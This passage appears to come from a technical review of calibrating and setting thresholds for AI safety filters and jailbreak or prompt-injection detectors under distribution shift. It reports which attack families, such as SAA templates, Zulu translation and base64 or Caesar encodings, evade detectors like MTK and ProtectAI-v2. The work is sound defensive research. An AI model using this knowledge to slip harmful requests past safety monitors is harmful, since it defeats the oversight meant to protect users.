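| B, phishing email | 0.85 | 1.73 | 1.81 | 0.86 |
| C, Python process | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| D, neighbour's lock | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| E, heist film | 0.55 | 0.20 | −0.28 | 0.43 |
| F, nerve-agent story | 0.40 | −0.41 | −1.10 | 0.25 |
| H, Enigma machine | 0.20 | −1.39 | −2.44 | 0.08 |

The prompts stay in the same order, so AUROC is still 0.875. But at a threshold of 0.5 the filter no longer flags the heist film, and F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.75. The new probability reaches 0.5 at an old score of 0.60, so calibrating the scores and cutting at 0.5 has the same effect as moving the old threshold to 0.60. It still doesn't give the best F1 of 0.80, which requires a cut-off between 0.15 and 0.25 on the new probabilities. (Ten prompts are far too few for a reliable curve, and these are the same prompts that the curve was fitted to.)

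*Beta calibration*, a paper on an alternative method, describes the logistic curve by its slope and its location, which is the score where the curve crosses 0.5. Only the location matters for a threshold of 0.5. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, which stays 0 when multiplied by 1.36, so changing the slope alone would have changed none of the ten decisions. Subtracting 0.55 moved the heist film below the threshold. A recalibration slope far from 1 therefore doesn't show that a threshold of 0.5 is in the wrong place. At other thresholds, such as 0.1, the slope matters too.

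### A calibration map frozen on the source data

Luo and colleagues fitted a Platt curve to their harmfulness score on 30% of the in-distribution data, then applied the curve unchanged to every new domain. The table shows each measure before and after calibration.

| Domain | ECE before | ECE after | Slope before | Slope after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.545 | 1.019 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
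| WildJailbreak | 0.366 | 0.146 | 0.508 | 0.994 | 0.272 | 0.104 |
| Paraphrases | 0.203 | 0.065 | 0.320 | 0.626 | 0.202 | 0.135 |
| English round trip | 0.041 | 0.171 | 0.761 | 1.488 | 0.045 | 0.096 |
| Chinese | 0.247 | 0.138 | 0.434 | 0.847 | 0.222 | 0.170 |
| French | 0.232 | 0.123 | 0.419 | 0.819 | 0.234 | 0.192 |

The map almost eliminated the calibration error on the source data. It removed 60% of the ECE on WildJailbreak, 68% on paraphrases, and a little under half on Chinese and French, but it quadrupled the ECE on the English round trip.

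The map multiplies every log-odds by about 0.51, so the slope on each new domain is about 1.95 times what it was before. The slope on WildJailbreak was almost perfect after the map because the raw scores there were too extreme to about the same degree as on the source data. But the probabilities were still well off, with an ECE of 0.146. On paraphrases, the raw scores were too extreme by more than on the source data, so a map fitted to the source data did not correct them enough.

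Weighting the classes equally, as described in the previous section, also reduced ECE on WildJailbreak, to 0.149. The two reductions, 0.220 and 0.217, add up to more than the original ECE of 0.366, so they must partly correct the same error. That error likely comes from the mix of the training data. The decision trees were trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but 78% of the held-out prompts were harmful. Elkan's correction for such a change multiplies the odds of harm by 3.45 here, which turns a score of 0.5 into a probability of 0.78. A map fitted to data with the held-out mix would include this correction, which would help on WildJailbreak only if most prompts there were harmful too.

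That conflicts with the earlier limit of 35% on the share of WildJailbreak prompts that were harmful. The limit assumed that the reported F1 was for the harmful class, which is probably wrong. When Luo and colleagues encoded both classes with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, the score ranked prompts at chance and had an ECE of 0.746. If the score carries no information, the share of harmful prompts is roughly the same at every score, and an ECE that large is possible only if about 75% or more of the prompts belong to one class. The researchers made the encoded and paraphrased sets from the held-out prompts, so these sets probably kept the 78% share. Flagging every paraphrase would then give an F1 of 0.873 for the harmful class, but the relocated threshold reached only 0.769.

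The researchers don't say which kind of F1 they used, but the figures fit together better if it was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. With macro F1, the 35% limit no longer follows, and the rarity of harmless prompts in WildJailbreak could have lowered F1 there. The differences between reported F1 values still show how much one threshold improves on another.

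### Miscalibrated from the start, or by the shift

A classifier's scores can be badly calibrated on new data for two reasons. They may never have been calibrated, even on the source data, in which case source labels are enough to detect and correct the error. Or they may have been calibrated on the source data and become miscalibrated when the data changed, in which case a map fitted to the source data can't correct them.

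The bell-curve example shows the second case. With class means of 0 and 2 and equal classes, a score of s has log-odds of 2s − 2, so a developer could calibrate it perfectly on the source data. If both classes then move down by 1, the true log-odds become 2s. The old calibration map understates the odds of harm by a factor of 7.4 at every score, and gives a prompt with an even chance of being harmful a probability of only 0.12. The frozen threshold loses 0.188 of F1, and none of that loss comes from poor calibration on the source data.

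The harmfulness score on WildJailbreak was mostly the first case. As mentioned earlier, the threshold that Luo and colleagues derived by calibrating the score on source data had an F1 of 0.667 there, close to the oracle's 0.678. It used no target labels, but did as well as the threshold relocated with a labelled fifth of the target data. This gives another way to split the total loss of 0.366:

| Part of the loss on WildJailbreak | F1 |
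|---|---|
| Avoidable by calibrating on the source data | 0.108 |
| Threshold gap that remained after calibration | 0.011 |
| Fall in the best attainable F1 | 0.259 |
| Correction, because 0.5 was not the best source threshold | −0.012 |

Poor calibration on the source data therefore accounts for about 30% of the total loss and 91% of the threshold gap. Most of the total loss would have remained under any threshold. On the domains where AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.86, the calibrated source rule was within 0.006 to 0.020 of the oracle.

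An ordinary validation test would barely have revealed the problem, because replacing the 0.5 threshold with a better one raised F1 by only 0.012 on the source data. The same threshold error can lower F1 much more on new data. A classifier that separates the classes well places few source prompts near the threshold, but a shift can move many prompts there.

The bell curves can reproduce this. Suppose the harmless scores have mean 0 on both datasets, while the harmful scores have mean 3 on the source data and 1.5 on the target data, again with equal classes and a standard deviation of 1.

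| Threshold | F1 on source data | F1 on target data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.46, the best on the source data | 0.933 | 0.650 |
| 1.80 | 0.921 | 0.539 |

The same mistake causes a loss of 0.012 on the source data and 0.111 on the target data. The loss of 0.108 on WildJailbreak also came from poor calibration and the shift together, although the developer could have prevented it without knowing anything about the shift.

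This result does not hold for every score. Another score that Luo and colleagues tested, the one with the threshold gap of 0.305, had an ECE of 0.056 on the source data and 0.379 on WildJailbreak, with both classes weighted equally in each case. Most of its calibration error appeared with the shift, so better calibration beforehand would have done little to prevent it.

### Why the map harmed the English round trip

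The raw score worked as well on the English round trip as on the source data, so it needed no correction. Applying the frozen map there more than doubled the Brier score and raised ECE.

The slopes provide part of the explanation. Calibrating the English scores required multiplying their log-odds by about 0.76, but the map multiplied them by about 0.51. Leaving aside any constant term, this put the corrected probabilities too close to 0.5. For example, a raw score of 0.95 became 0.82 when it should have become 0.90.

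The difference in slope can't be the whole explanation. If the map and the correct curve both crossed 0.5 at a raw score of 0.5, that difference would change no probability by more than 0.09, only about half of the observed ECE. The curves probably crossed 0.5 at different scores. This could have happened because the English test set had a different class mix from the data used to fit the map, or because translating the prompts and then translating them back moved the scores of both classes in the same direction. Luo and colleagues report neither the map's constant nor the class mix of the English set, so their results can't confirm either explanation. Refitting only the constant on some labelled English prompts would show how much of the error the constant causes, and repeating this with equal class weights would help separate the two explanations.

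The researchers also don't report F1 for the calibrated rule on these prompts, so they show only that the probabilities got worse. The decisions may have been harmed less. An operator who uses only the flags could see no change, while one who sends every prompt with a probability above 0.9 to a human reviewer could suddenly send far fewer.

### Good calibration without good decisions

In the earlier example, the filter gave all ten prompts a score of 0.4, equal to the prevalence, so its scores were perfectly calibrated but did not rank the prompts. An operator whose weighting of the two kinds of error implies a threshold of 0.3 would block all ten, and one whose weighting implies 0.5 would block none. Because the scores are identical, no threshold can separate the pipe bomb prompt from the lentil soup prompt.

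With such a score, choosing the threshold by F1 means flagging everything, as explained earlier. Lipton and colleagues discuss this for software that assigns subject headings to biomedical articles from a set of 26,853. If a classifier loses the features it needs to recognise a rare heading, it will often still assign that heading at the threshold that maximises F1.

ECE can also fall without the filter improving. On base64-encoded prompts, the frozen Platt map reduced the harmfulness score's ECE from 0.708 to 0.283, but AUROC stayed at 0.507.

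Conversely, a badly calibrated score can still have a good threshold. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, which assume that features are independent within each class, usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but tend to rank examples correctly. He recommends finding their threshold empirically instead of applying the cost-based formula to their output. Changing the share of harmless examples in the training data to make 0.5 the right threshold is unlikely to help, because the probabilities would still be wrong.

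### Discrimination loss and calibration loss

Speaker recognition involves deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. Researchers in the field have long had a way to separate ranking errors from calibration errors. In *Application-independent evaluation of speaker detection*, Brümmer and du Preez (2006) proposed judging systems by their likelihood ratios instead of their yes-or-no decisions. A likelihood ratio (LR) of 10 means that the evidence is ten times as probable if the speakers are the same as if they are different. For a safety classifier, the corresponding ratio compares harmful with harmless prompts, and it equals the odds of harm divided by the odds implied by the prevalence.

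The measure is called Cllr, and in terms of safety it is

Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over harmful prompts + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over harmless prompts]

Lower scores are better, and a system that always outputs LR = 1 scores exactly 1. Confident mistakes raise the score a lot. For example, a harmful prompt with an LR of 1/1,000 adds about 10 to its class's sum, while one with an LR of 1 adds 1.

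To split the measure, an analyst looks for the best possible calibration of the test scores that never reverses their order. An algorithm called PAV (pool adjacent violators) finds it by going through the scores in order and averaging the labels wherever a higher score would otherwise get a lower probability. The Cllr of the new scores is the minimum Cllr, and

calibration loss = Cllr − minimum Cllr

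*Validation of an ECAPA-TDNN system for Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2023) still uses this formula, and calls the minimum Cllr the discrimination loss.

For the ten prompts, Cllr is 0.638. PAV gives the top two prompts a probability of 1 and the bottom four a probability of 0. The middle four alternate between harmless and harmful, so each gets 0.5. Minimum Cllr is then 0.405, which leaves a calibration loss of about 0.23, or 37% of the total. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) recommends reading this percentage as the share of Cllr due to miscalibration. With only ten prompts, the percentage is probably too high, because PAV uses the test labels and fits them too closely, much as an oracle threshold does.

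Calibration loss and the threshold gap both compare the actual result with the best one possible without reordering the scores. But the threshold gap applies to one threshold, while Cllr can be interpreted as an expected cost over a range of applications, as Brümmer and du Preez show. Calibration loss can therefore reveal scores that are too extreme even if the decisions at 0.5 are right. Cllr also averages within each class before combining the averages, so a change in prevalence alone doesn't affect it if the likelihood ratios stay the same.

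The threshold gap can be large even when no threshold would make the filter useful, as the earlier example of pure noise showed. Calibration loss does not have this problem. For the constant score of 0.4, Cllr and minimum Cllr are both 1, so the calibration loss is 0 and all of the loss comes from poor discrimination.

Cllr is less useful for predicting how a particular filter will perform, because it covers thresholds the operator will never use. The 2021 speaker-verification study partly addresses this by also weighting Cllr for a setting where only 1% of comparisons involve the same speaker. Training for this version improved its value on test data without worsening the equally weighted version.

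The problem in the English round trip also occurs in speaker recognition. *A discriminative condition-aware backend for speaker verification* (2019) calibrated a standard system on several datasets and found that no dataset was best for every test set. The choice did not affect discrimination, because each calibration map kept the scores in order. With the paper's proposed system, even changing the random seed for training appeared to affect calibration significantly, but not discrimination. Two training runs of the same classifier could therefore have similar AUROCs and still need different thresholds.

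## Does a threshold set on harmless inputs keep its false positive rate?

Shill and Nandi set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, and they needed no machine-written texts to do so. A developer can set up a safety filter the same way, using the benign quantile rule. The developer scores m harmless prompts, chooses a tolerable false positive rate α, and puts the threshold τ at the score that only a share α of those prompts exceed:

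τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the m harmless scores

In the earlier table of ten prompts, allowing one false alarm among the six harmless prompts puts the threshold at 0.55, the second-highest harmless score. The filter then flags the Python question and three of the four harmful prompts, for an F1 of 0.75.

The false positive rate usually stays near its target on new harmless prompts from the same source. On harmless prompts from other sources, it was six times the target in one test and a fifth of the target in another.

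### Why security teams use the rule

Harmless prompts are easy to collect, but examples of attacks are scarce, and future attacks may not resemble them. A threshold set on harmless prompts also doesn't depend on how common attacks are, unlike the threshold that maximizes F1.

Most traffic is harmless, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of detectors for prompt injection, calculates how often one detector's flags would be correct in different mixes of traffic. With 90 harmless prompts for every 10 injections, 89.3% of its flags would be correct. With 999 harmless prompts for every injection, only 7.0% would be, which is about 13 false alarms for each injection caught. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) notes that false alarms also interrupt legitimate work and reduce users' trust in the filter.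 Developers therefore often fix the false positive rate at 5% or 1% and measure how many attacks the filter catches at that rate. This rule sets the threshold using only harmless inputs, so it doesn't control recall, the share of attacks caught.

### Sampling error

The threshold depends on which harmless prompts happen to be in the calibration set. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the resulting error without any assumption about the shape of the score distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the m calibration prompts above a threshold differs from the true share by at most

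ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

at every possible threshold at once. For 500 prompts and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(40) is 3.689, so ε = √(3.689/1000) = 0.061. A threshold that flags 1% of the 500 prompts is therefore guaranteed only to flag no more than 7.1% of further prompts from the same source.

The typical error is much smaller than the DKW bound. If the true rate is 1%, the share flagged in a sample of 500 has a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99/500) = 0.0044, so in about 95% of samples it falls within 0.9 percentage points of the true rate. The DKW bound is wider mainly because it also has to cover thresholds in the middle of the distribution, where the share above the threshold varies most from sample to sample. The next table compares the two.

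| Harmless prompts | Target rate | DKW bound, 95% | Binomial error, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 9.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 500 | 5% | 6.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 500 | 1% | 6.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |

An error of 0.9 percentage points is still large when the target false positive rate is 1%. Only five of the 500 calibration prompts score above the threshold, so a few unusual prompts can change it a lot. Getting within 0.2 percentage points of the target takes about 10,000 harmless prompts.

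Luo and colleagues tested the rule on their harmfulness score. With 500 harmless calibration prompts and a 1% target, the false positive rate in distribution was 1.2%. The expected rate is also about 1.2%, because the threshold lies near the sixth-highest of the 500 scores, and on average 6/501 of new prompts from the same source score higher than that. In another test, they split 774 harmless prompts in half, set thresholds on one half and checked them on the other. A 5% target gave a false positive rate of 5.7%, and a 10% target gave 11.1%. Both differences from the target are well within sampling error.

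### Changes in harmless traffic

More calibration prompts don't help if the harmless prompts in use differ from those in the calibration set. Luo and colleagues add a term for this, γ, the largest difference at any threshold between the shares of harmless prompts that score above it in the two sources. The false positive rate on the new source is then at most

α + ε + γ

As m grows, ε shrinks towards zero but γ stays the same. An operator can't calculate γ from the calibration prompts alone.

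In the bell-curve example, harmless scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of harmless prompts. Harmful scores have mean 2. The table shows how much the false positive rate changes at that threshold when the scores of both classes move by the same amount.

| Movement of all scores | False positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4% | 0.260 | 0.921 |
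| −0.5 | 1.6% | 0.442 | 0.921 |
| 0 | 5.0% | 0.639 | 0.921 |
| +0.5 | 12.6% | 0.804 | 0.921 |
| +1 | 26.0% | 0.912 | 0.921 |

A shift of half a standard deviation in the scores can multiply the false positive rate by 2.5 or divide it by three. An upward shift also raises recall, so a developer who tested the filter only on attacks would think it had improved.

The bound is loose here too. When all scores rise by 1, γ is 0.383, but the false positive rate rises by only 0.210, because the two harmless distributions differ most near their centres and less near the threshold.

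### From curated prompts to real users

*Beyond AUROC* tests the rule on four detectors that read a language model's internal signals, and on a baseline that measures perplexity, or how improbable the text is. The tests cover four language models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and twelve families of jailbreak. One internal detector, MTK, compares each prompt's representation, layer by layer, with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. It flags a prompt if its pattern of neighbours would be unusual for a harmless prompt.

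The researchers set thresholds to give a 5% false positive rate on 200 ordinary instructions from Dolly. They then applied these thresholds to harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, taken from ToxicChat and WildChat. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model. GradSafe, which compares gradients inside the model, had the highest rate of any detector, 30.4% on Mistral.

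With only 200 calibration prompts, some of the 20 combinations of detector and language model would exceed a 5% false positive rate by chance. The researchers estimated that chance could raise the rate to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 combinations exceeded that on ToxicChat. About half would exceed even the 14.6% that the DKW bound allows.

MTK and one other detector, a linear probe, also used Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text when computing or learning their scores. New Dolly prompts may therefore score as especially harmless on these two detectors. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GradSafe and the perplexity baseline didn't use Dolly that way and also went over the target on ToxicChat with all four models.

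Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed the false positive rates only slightly. Setting MTK's threshold on ToxicChat instead of Dolly gave fewer false positives even when the ToxicChat samples were no larger, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly.

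When the researchers reset the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, MTK's false positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but detection fell too. The table gives the linear probe's results, with recall averaged over the twelve jailbreak families.

| Language model | False positive rate on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold |
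|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 0.954 | 0.705 |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 0.880 | 0.683 |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 0.765 | 0.506 |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 0.765 | 0.403 |

Recalibration didn't make the probe worse at telling attacks from harmless prompts. The higher recall before recalibration came with 2.5 to 4 times the intended number of false alarms on real traffic. MTK shows the same trade-off with Llama-2 on one attack family, nanoGCG, where it caught 39 of the 42 attacks at the Dolly threshold but only 18 at the ToxicChat threshold. A recall figure from a test with curated harmless prompts can therefore be far too optimistic, even if the stated false positive rate is correct for those prompts.

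Calibrating on real traffic is difficult because the developer must first remove the attacks. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 prompts to set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate, and the ten highest-scoring prompts are unrecognised attacks. Those ten account for all the flags the target allows, so the threshold lands at the highest harmless score and the filter flags almost no harmless prompts in use. WildChat's harmless labels were assigned automatically, so some of the apparent false positives there may also be mislabelled prompts.

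### High AUROC with little detection

Even at the corrected false positive rate, MTK missed nearly all attacks from some families that it ranked well. The clearest case is SAA, a family that puts a harmful request into a fixed template and adds an optimised string of characters. On Llama-2, MTK's AUROC for SAA was 0.942, but it caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%. It caught all of them at a false positive rate of 7.6%.

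The test set had 500 harmless prompts, so those two rates correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms. Accepting 11 more false alarms would have raised recall from 0.114 to 1.

If the scores of harmless inputs and attacks followed bell curves with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.942 would give a recall of about 0.72 at a 5% false positive rate. The next table makes the same comparison for other attack families. Its "expected" column is calculated at a false positive rate of exactly 5%, while the actual rates were between 3.2% and 5.4%.

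| Attack family | Language model | AUROC | Recall expected from bell curves | Actual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | Llama-2 | 0.942 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| SAA | Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.63 | 0.002 |
| Zulu translation | Llama-2 | 0.902 | 0.57 | 0.034 |
| AutoDAN | Mistral | 0.925 | 0.65 | 0.108 |
| DrAttack | Llama-2 | 0.922 | 0.64 | 0.584 |
| PAIR | Llama-2 | 0.936 | 0.69 | 0.768 |

MTK had almost the same AUROC for AutoDAN on Mistral and DrAttack on Llama-2, but it caught more than five times as large a share of the DrAttack prompts.

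Suppose a filter scores 100 harmless prompts and 20 attacks. Six harmless prompts score above 0.80, all 20 attacks score between 0.78 and 0.79, and the other 94 harmless prompts score below 0.78. Each attack outscores 94 of the 100 harmless prompts, so AUROC is 0.94. If five false alarms are allowed, the threshold is the sixth-highest harmless score, which is above 0.80, so the filter catches no attacks. If six are allowed, the threshold drops to the seventh-highest harmless score, which is below 0.78, so the filter catches all 20.

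More generally, if a filter catches no attacks at a false positive rate of α, a share α or more of harmless prompts must score at least as high as every attack. AUROC can still be as high as 1 − α. So a filter can have an AUROC of 0.95 on an attack family and miss every attack in it at a 5% false positive rate, and at a 1% rate the AUROC can be 0.99.

The figures for SAA on Llama-2 fit this pattern. MTK caught every attack at a false positive rate of 7.6%, so each attack must score higher than at least 92.4% of harmless prompts. At a false positive rate of 5.4%, it missed 88.6% of the attacks, so those attacks score higher than at most 94.6% of harmless prompts. Most of the attacks must therefore score just below the threshold that gives the 5.4% rate. These limits alone put AUROC between 0.927 and 0.952, and the reported value is 0.942.

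The original SAA prompts probably have similar scores because they share a template and contain the same request, differing mainly in the added string. The researchers therefore built a second set with 850 different requests in the same template. MTK caught only 11.2% of these on Llama-2, although AUROC was 0.940. When the researchers removed the added string, MTK caught 93.5%.

Bunched scores also make recall unpredictable. With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% target, sampling error can easily shift the false positive rate by three points. Lowering the threshold enough to catch all of the SAA attacks instead of 11.4% would raise the false positive rate by less than that. A developer who uses only harmless prompts can't know that such a small change would catch them all.

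The problem extended beyond MTK. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and language model, 11 had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but recall below 0.20 at the 5% target. Nine still did when SAA was excluded, and Zulu translation was one such family in eight of those nine. Other misses occurred because some detectors ranked certain families badly.

Results were worse with a 1% target. No internal detector had an average recall above 0.416 on any of the language models. On Llama-3, MTK beat the linear probe on AUROC (0.962 against 0.938) and on recall at the 5% target (0.742 against 0.683). But at the 1% target, MTK's recall was 0.174 against the probe's 0.416, so a developer who chose MTK for its higher AUROC would have picked the worse filter for that target.

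*Beyond AUROC* recommends reporting recall for each attack family at a stated low false positive rate, along with the false positive rate measured on realistic traffic. Another option is partial AUROC, which measures the area under the ROC curve only over a chosen range of false positive rates. For SAA on Llama-2, average recall over false positive rates from 0 to 5.4% is at most 0.114, so partial AUROC over that range would have shown the problem that ordinary AUROC didn't.

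The researchers also changed the score itself by replacing 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with prompts shaped like SAA attacks, then reset the threshold for a 5% false positive rate. On Llama-3, recall on SAA rose from 0.002 to 1, while average recall on the other eleven families fell from 0.785 to 0.727. Replacing the same prompts with ordinary malicious ones left recall on SAA at 0.002. On Mistral, the SAA-shaped prompts lowered recall on SAA from 0.438 to 0.324 and average recall on the other families from 0.472 to 0.095. Each of these figures is an average over only three sets of reference prompts, but the changes are large. Improving detection of one attack family can therefore reduce detection of others at the same false positive rate.

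### Twenty regulatory domains

Dolly and ToxicChat are very different collections, and thresholds might transfer better between similar ones. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tests a score for spotting breaches of regulations in 20 domains, including data protection, health privacy and finance. The researchers average a language model's internal activations separately over compliant cases and over violations. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the score measures how far a new case lies along it.

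They worked out a direction and a threshold in each of 20 domains, then applied both unchanged to each of the other 19, for a total of 380 ordered pairs.

| | Same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| False positive rate at a 5% threshold | 5% | median 7%, 95th percentile 26–31% |
| Accuracy at a threshold midway between the classes | 0.903 | mean 0.880, worst cases 0.556 |
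| ECE after Platt scaling | 0.023 | 0.156 |

The ranking transferred almost perfectly on average, and AUROC was at least 0.79 for every pair. The typical threshold also transferred reasonably well, but in about one pair in 20, a threshold meant to flag 5% of compliant cases flagged more than a quarter of them. These failures are hard to see in the mean accuracy, which fell by only 0.023.

Sampling error probably explains much of the median. The test sets had between 16 and 100 compliant cases per domain, and the sets used to choose thresholds were about as small. With 100 cases, a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate would produce an average rate of nearly 6% even if nothing had changed between domains. With 16 cases, 5% is less than one case, so the threshold depends almost entirely on the highest score.

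Sampling error is a less convincing explanation for the worst pairs. With 100 cases in each set, it would put the 95th percentile at about 12%, less than half of what the researchers found. The smallest domains would have wider errors, but the researchers still found a long tail in a subset of 210 pairs less affected by small samples. Some domains therefore seem to need their own threshold, even though one direction ranks cases well in nearly all domains.

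### Thresholds that become too strict

A threshold can also become too high for new traffic, so that the filter raises few false alarms but misses attacks it could have caught. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), which studies safety probes after a developer updates the underlying language model, counts changes in either direction as failures. A probe "fails closed" if the update at least doubles its false positives and "fails open" if it at least halves them. If we apply the same limits to the target false positive rate, MTK with its Dolly thresholds failed closed on ToxicChat.

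Luo and colleagues set a threshold on their harmfulness score to flag 1% of 500 harmless prompts. On WildJailbreak, it flagged only 0.2% of the harmless prompts and caught 3% of the harmful ones, while an oracle threshold would have caught 25%. The same rule nearly matched the oracle's recall on paraphrases and the English round trip, so the harmless WildJailbreak prompts must have had unusually few high scores.

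Correcting the threshold would have made the filter much better, but even the oracle threshold missed three-quarters of the attacks. That is roughly what to expect at such a low false positive rate. If the scores of harmful and harmless inputs followed bell curves of equal width, WildJailbreak's AUROC of 0.850 would give a recall of about 0.20 at a 1% false positive rate.

The same thing happened on the JailbreakBench requests that Luo and colleagues used to test jailbreak wrappers. A threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on the original harmless prompts was higher than every score in the new set, so the filter blocked nothing. When the researchers recalibrated the threshold on harmless prompts matched to the new set, the filter blocked some prompts.

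Which way a threshold fails can depend on the harmless prompts used to set it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ProtectAI-v2, a prompt-injection detector, on a set of jailbreaks, using thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate on each of four sources of harmless text.

| Harmless text used to set the threshold | Share of jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|
| deepset | 0.136 |
| Harmless prompts from the jailbreak test set | 0.141 |
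| Documents from BIPIA | 0.581 |
| NotInject | 0.947 |

NotInject consists of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. Many detectors give these prompts high scores, so the threshold must be very high to flag only 1% of them. That is higher than ordinary harmless prompts require, and it makes the detector miss nearly every jailbreak.

Calibrating on the hardest harmless prompts is not a safe default. *PIDS-Bench* used the labels of such prompts to choose a threshold for a fine-tuned detector. Even with those labels, the detector could not catch half of the injections with a false positive rate below 15.5%. *Confidently Wrong* reports a more extreme case, in which attackers hide instructions in documents. Harmless documents scored so high that limiting the false positive rate to 1% raised ProtectAI-v2's threshold to the maximum score of 1, and the detector missed more than 98%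 of the attacks.

Operators are more likely to notice a threshold that is too low than one that is too high, because users complain when a filter blocks them, while missed attacks may go unseen. As with the chest X-rays, an operator who knows that attacks are rare can partly check the threshold by looking at the share of inputs the filter flags. If fewer than 1% of prompts are attacks and the filter flags 25% of traffic, it must be flagging at least 24% of harmless prompts. If a filter meant to have a 1% false positive rate flags only 0.2% of traffic, its threshold is too high for that traffic. Neither calculation measures how many attacks a corrected threshold would catch.

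## When has the ranking itself failed?

A filter's ranking has failed when its score no longer tends to put harmful inputs above harmless ones. Moving the threshold can't fix this failure, which is called ranking collapse. When a test gives only F1, ranking collapse can look like a misplaced threshold. An analyst can tell the two apart by finding the oracle threshold, which is the one that works best on labelled target data. If the filter does badly even at that threshold, a misplaced threshold is not the cause.

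### What counts as a bad oracle result

The same oracle F1 can be bad at one prevalence and good at another. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67 when half of the prompts are harmful and 0.18 when a tenth are, so an oracle F1 of 0.67 means the ranking has failed in the first case but still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in the second. Low prevalence alone can also lower the oracle F1, as in the bell-curve example.

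The analyst should therefore compare the oracle F1 with the F1 from flagging everything on the same data, and with the best source F1 at the same class mix. The analyst could also use recall at a fixed false positive rate. At a 5% false positive rate, an uninformative score flags about 5% of harmful prompts, whatever the prevalence.

Small test sets cause a different problem, the inflated oracle F1 mentioned earlier. Suppose a useless score ranks 1,000 prompts, ten of them harmful. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.02. But there is about a 26% chance that at least one harmful prompt lands among the 30 highest scores, in which case flagging only those 30 gives an F1 of at least 0.05. Lipton and colleagues simulated such a score with a million examples per run. When positives were rare enough, the fitted threshold flagged almost nothing, even though flagging everything has the best expected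 F1.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues measured this bias on real data in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024). They pooled the questionnaire scores of 44,503 people, 10% of whom had major depression, and drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes. In each sample they chose the cut-off with the highest sum of recall and specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared), then measured its accuracy on the same people.

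| People in the sample | Average overestimate of recall |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points |

The chosen cut-offs can vary widely too. Levis and colleagues cite an earlier study of another depression questionnaire, in which the best cut-off ranged from 5 to 17 in samples of 100 people and from 8 to 13 in samples of 1,000.

On average, this bias makes the oracle result too good, so a bad oracle result is stronger evidence that the ranking has failed than a good one is that it still holds. Choosing the threshold on one part of the data and testing it on another, as Schwarz did with the matched pairs, removes the bias but not the sampling noise. AUROC needs no threshold, but it is also noisy. With ten harmful prompts among 1,000, a score that ranks prompts at random has an AUROC between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of samples.

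### Encoding one class or both

In the study by Luo and colleagues, the ranking failed most clearly in the encoding tests described earlier. AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89 when they encoded only the harmful prompts. When they encoded both classes, it was 0.51 on base64, 0.52 on the Caesar cipher and 0.50 on rot13, a Caesar cipher that shifts letters by 13 places.

The loss also occurred with other language models and other scores. On Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Phi, the mean AUROC with both classes encoded was between 0.50 and 0.51. The five other scores the researchers tried on Llama had AUROCs between 0.486 and 0.518 on base64.

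A one-sided test can make a useless score look robust. Suppose encoding hides a prompt's content completely, so harmful and harmless encoded prompts get scores from the same bell curve, with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. Unencoded harmless prompts have mean 0 and unencoded harmful ones mean 2, as before. The threshold is 1, and the classes are equal in size.

| Encoded prompts | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
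|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.921 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.841 |
| Harmful only | 0.856 | 0.691 | 0.159 | 0.747 |
| Both classes | 0.500 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.580 |

The filter no longer detects harm in encoded text. It gives higher scores to encoded prompts, and all the encoded prompts in the second row happen to be harmful, so a developer who saw only the first two rows would wrongly conclude that encoding weakens the filter only a little.

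The oracle test doesn't detect this either. On the data in the second row, the best threshold gives an F1 of about 0.78, well above the 0.67 from flagging everything. Finding the best threshold can distinguish a threshold failure from a ranking failure only if the test data contain no other clue to the label.

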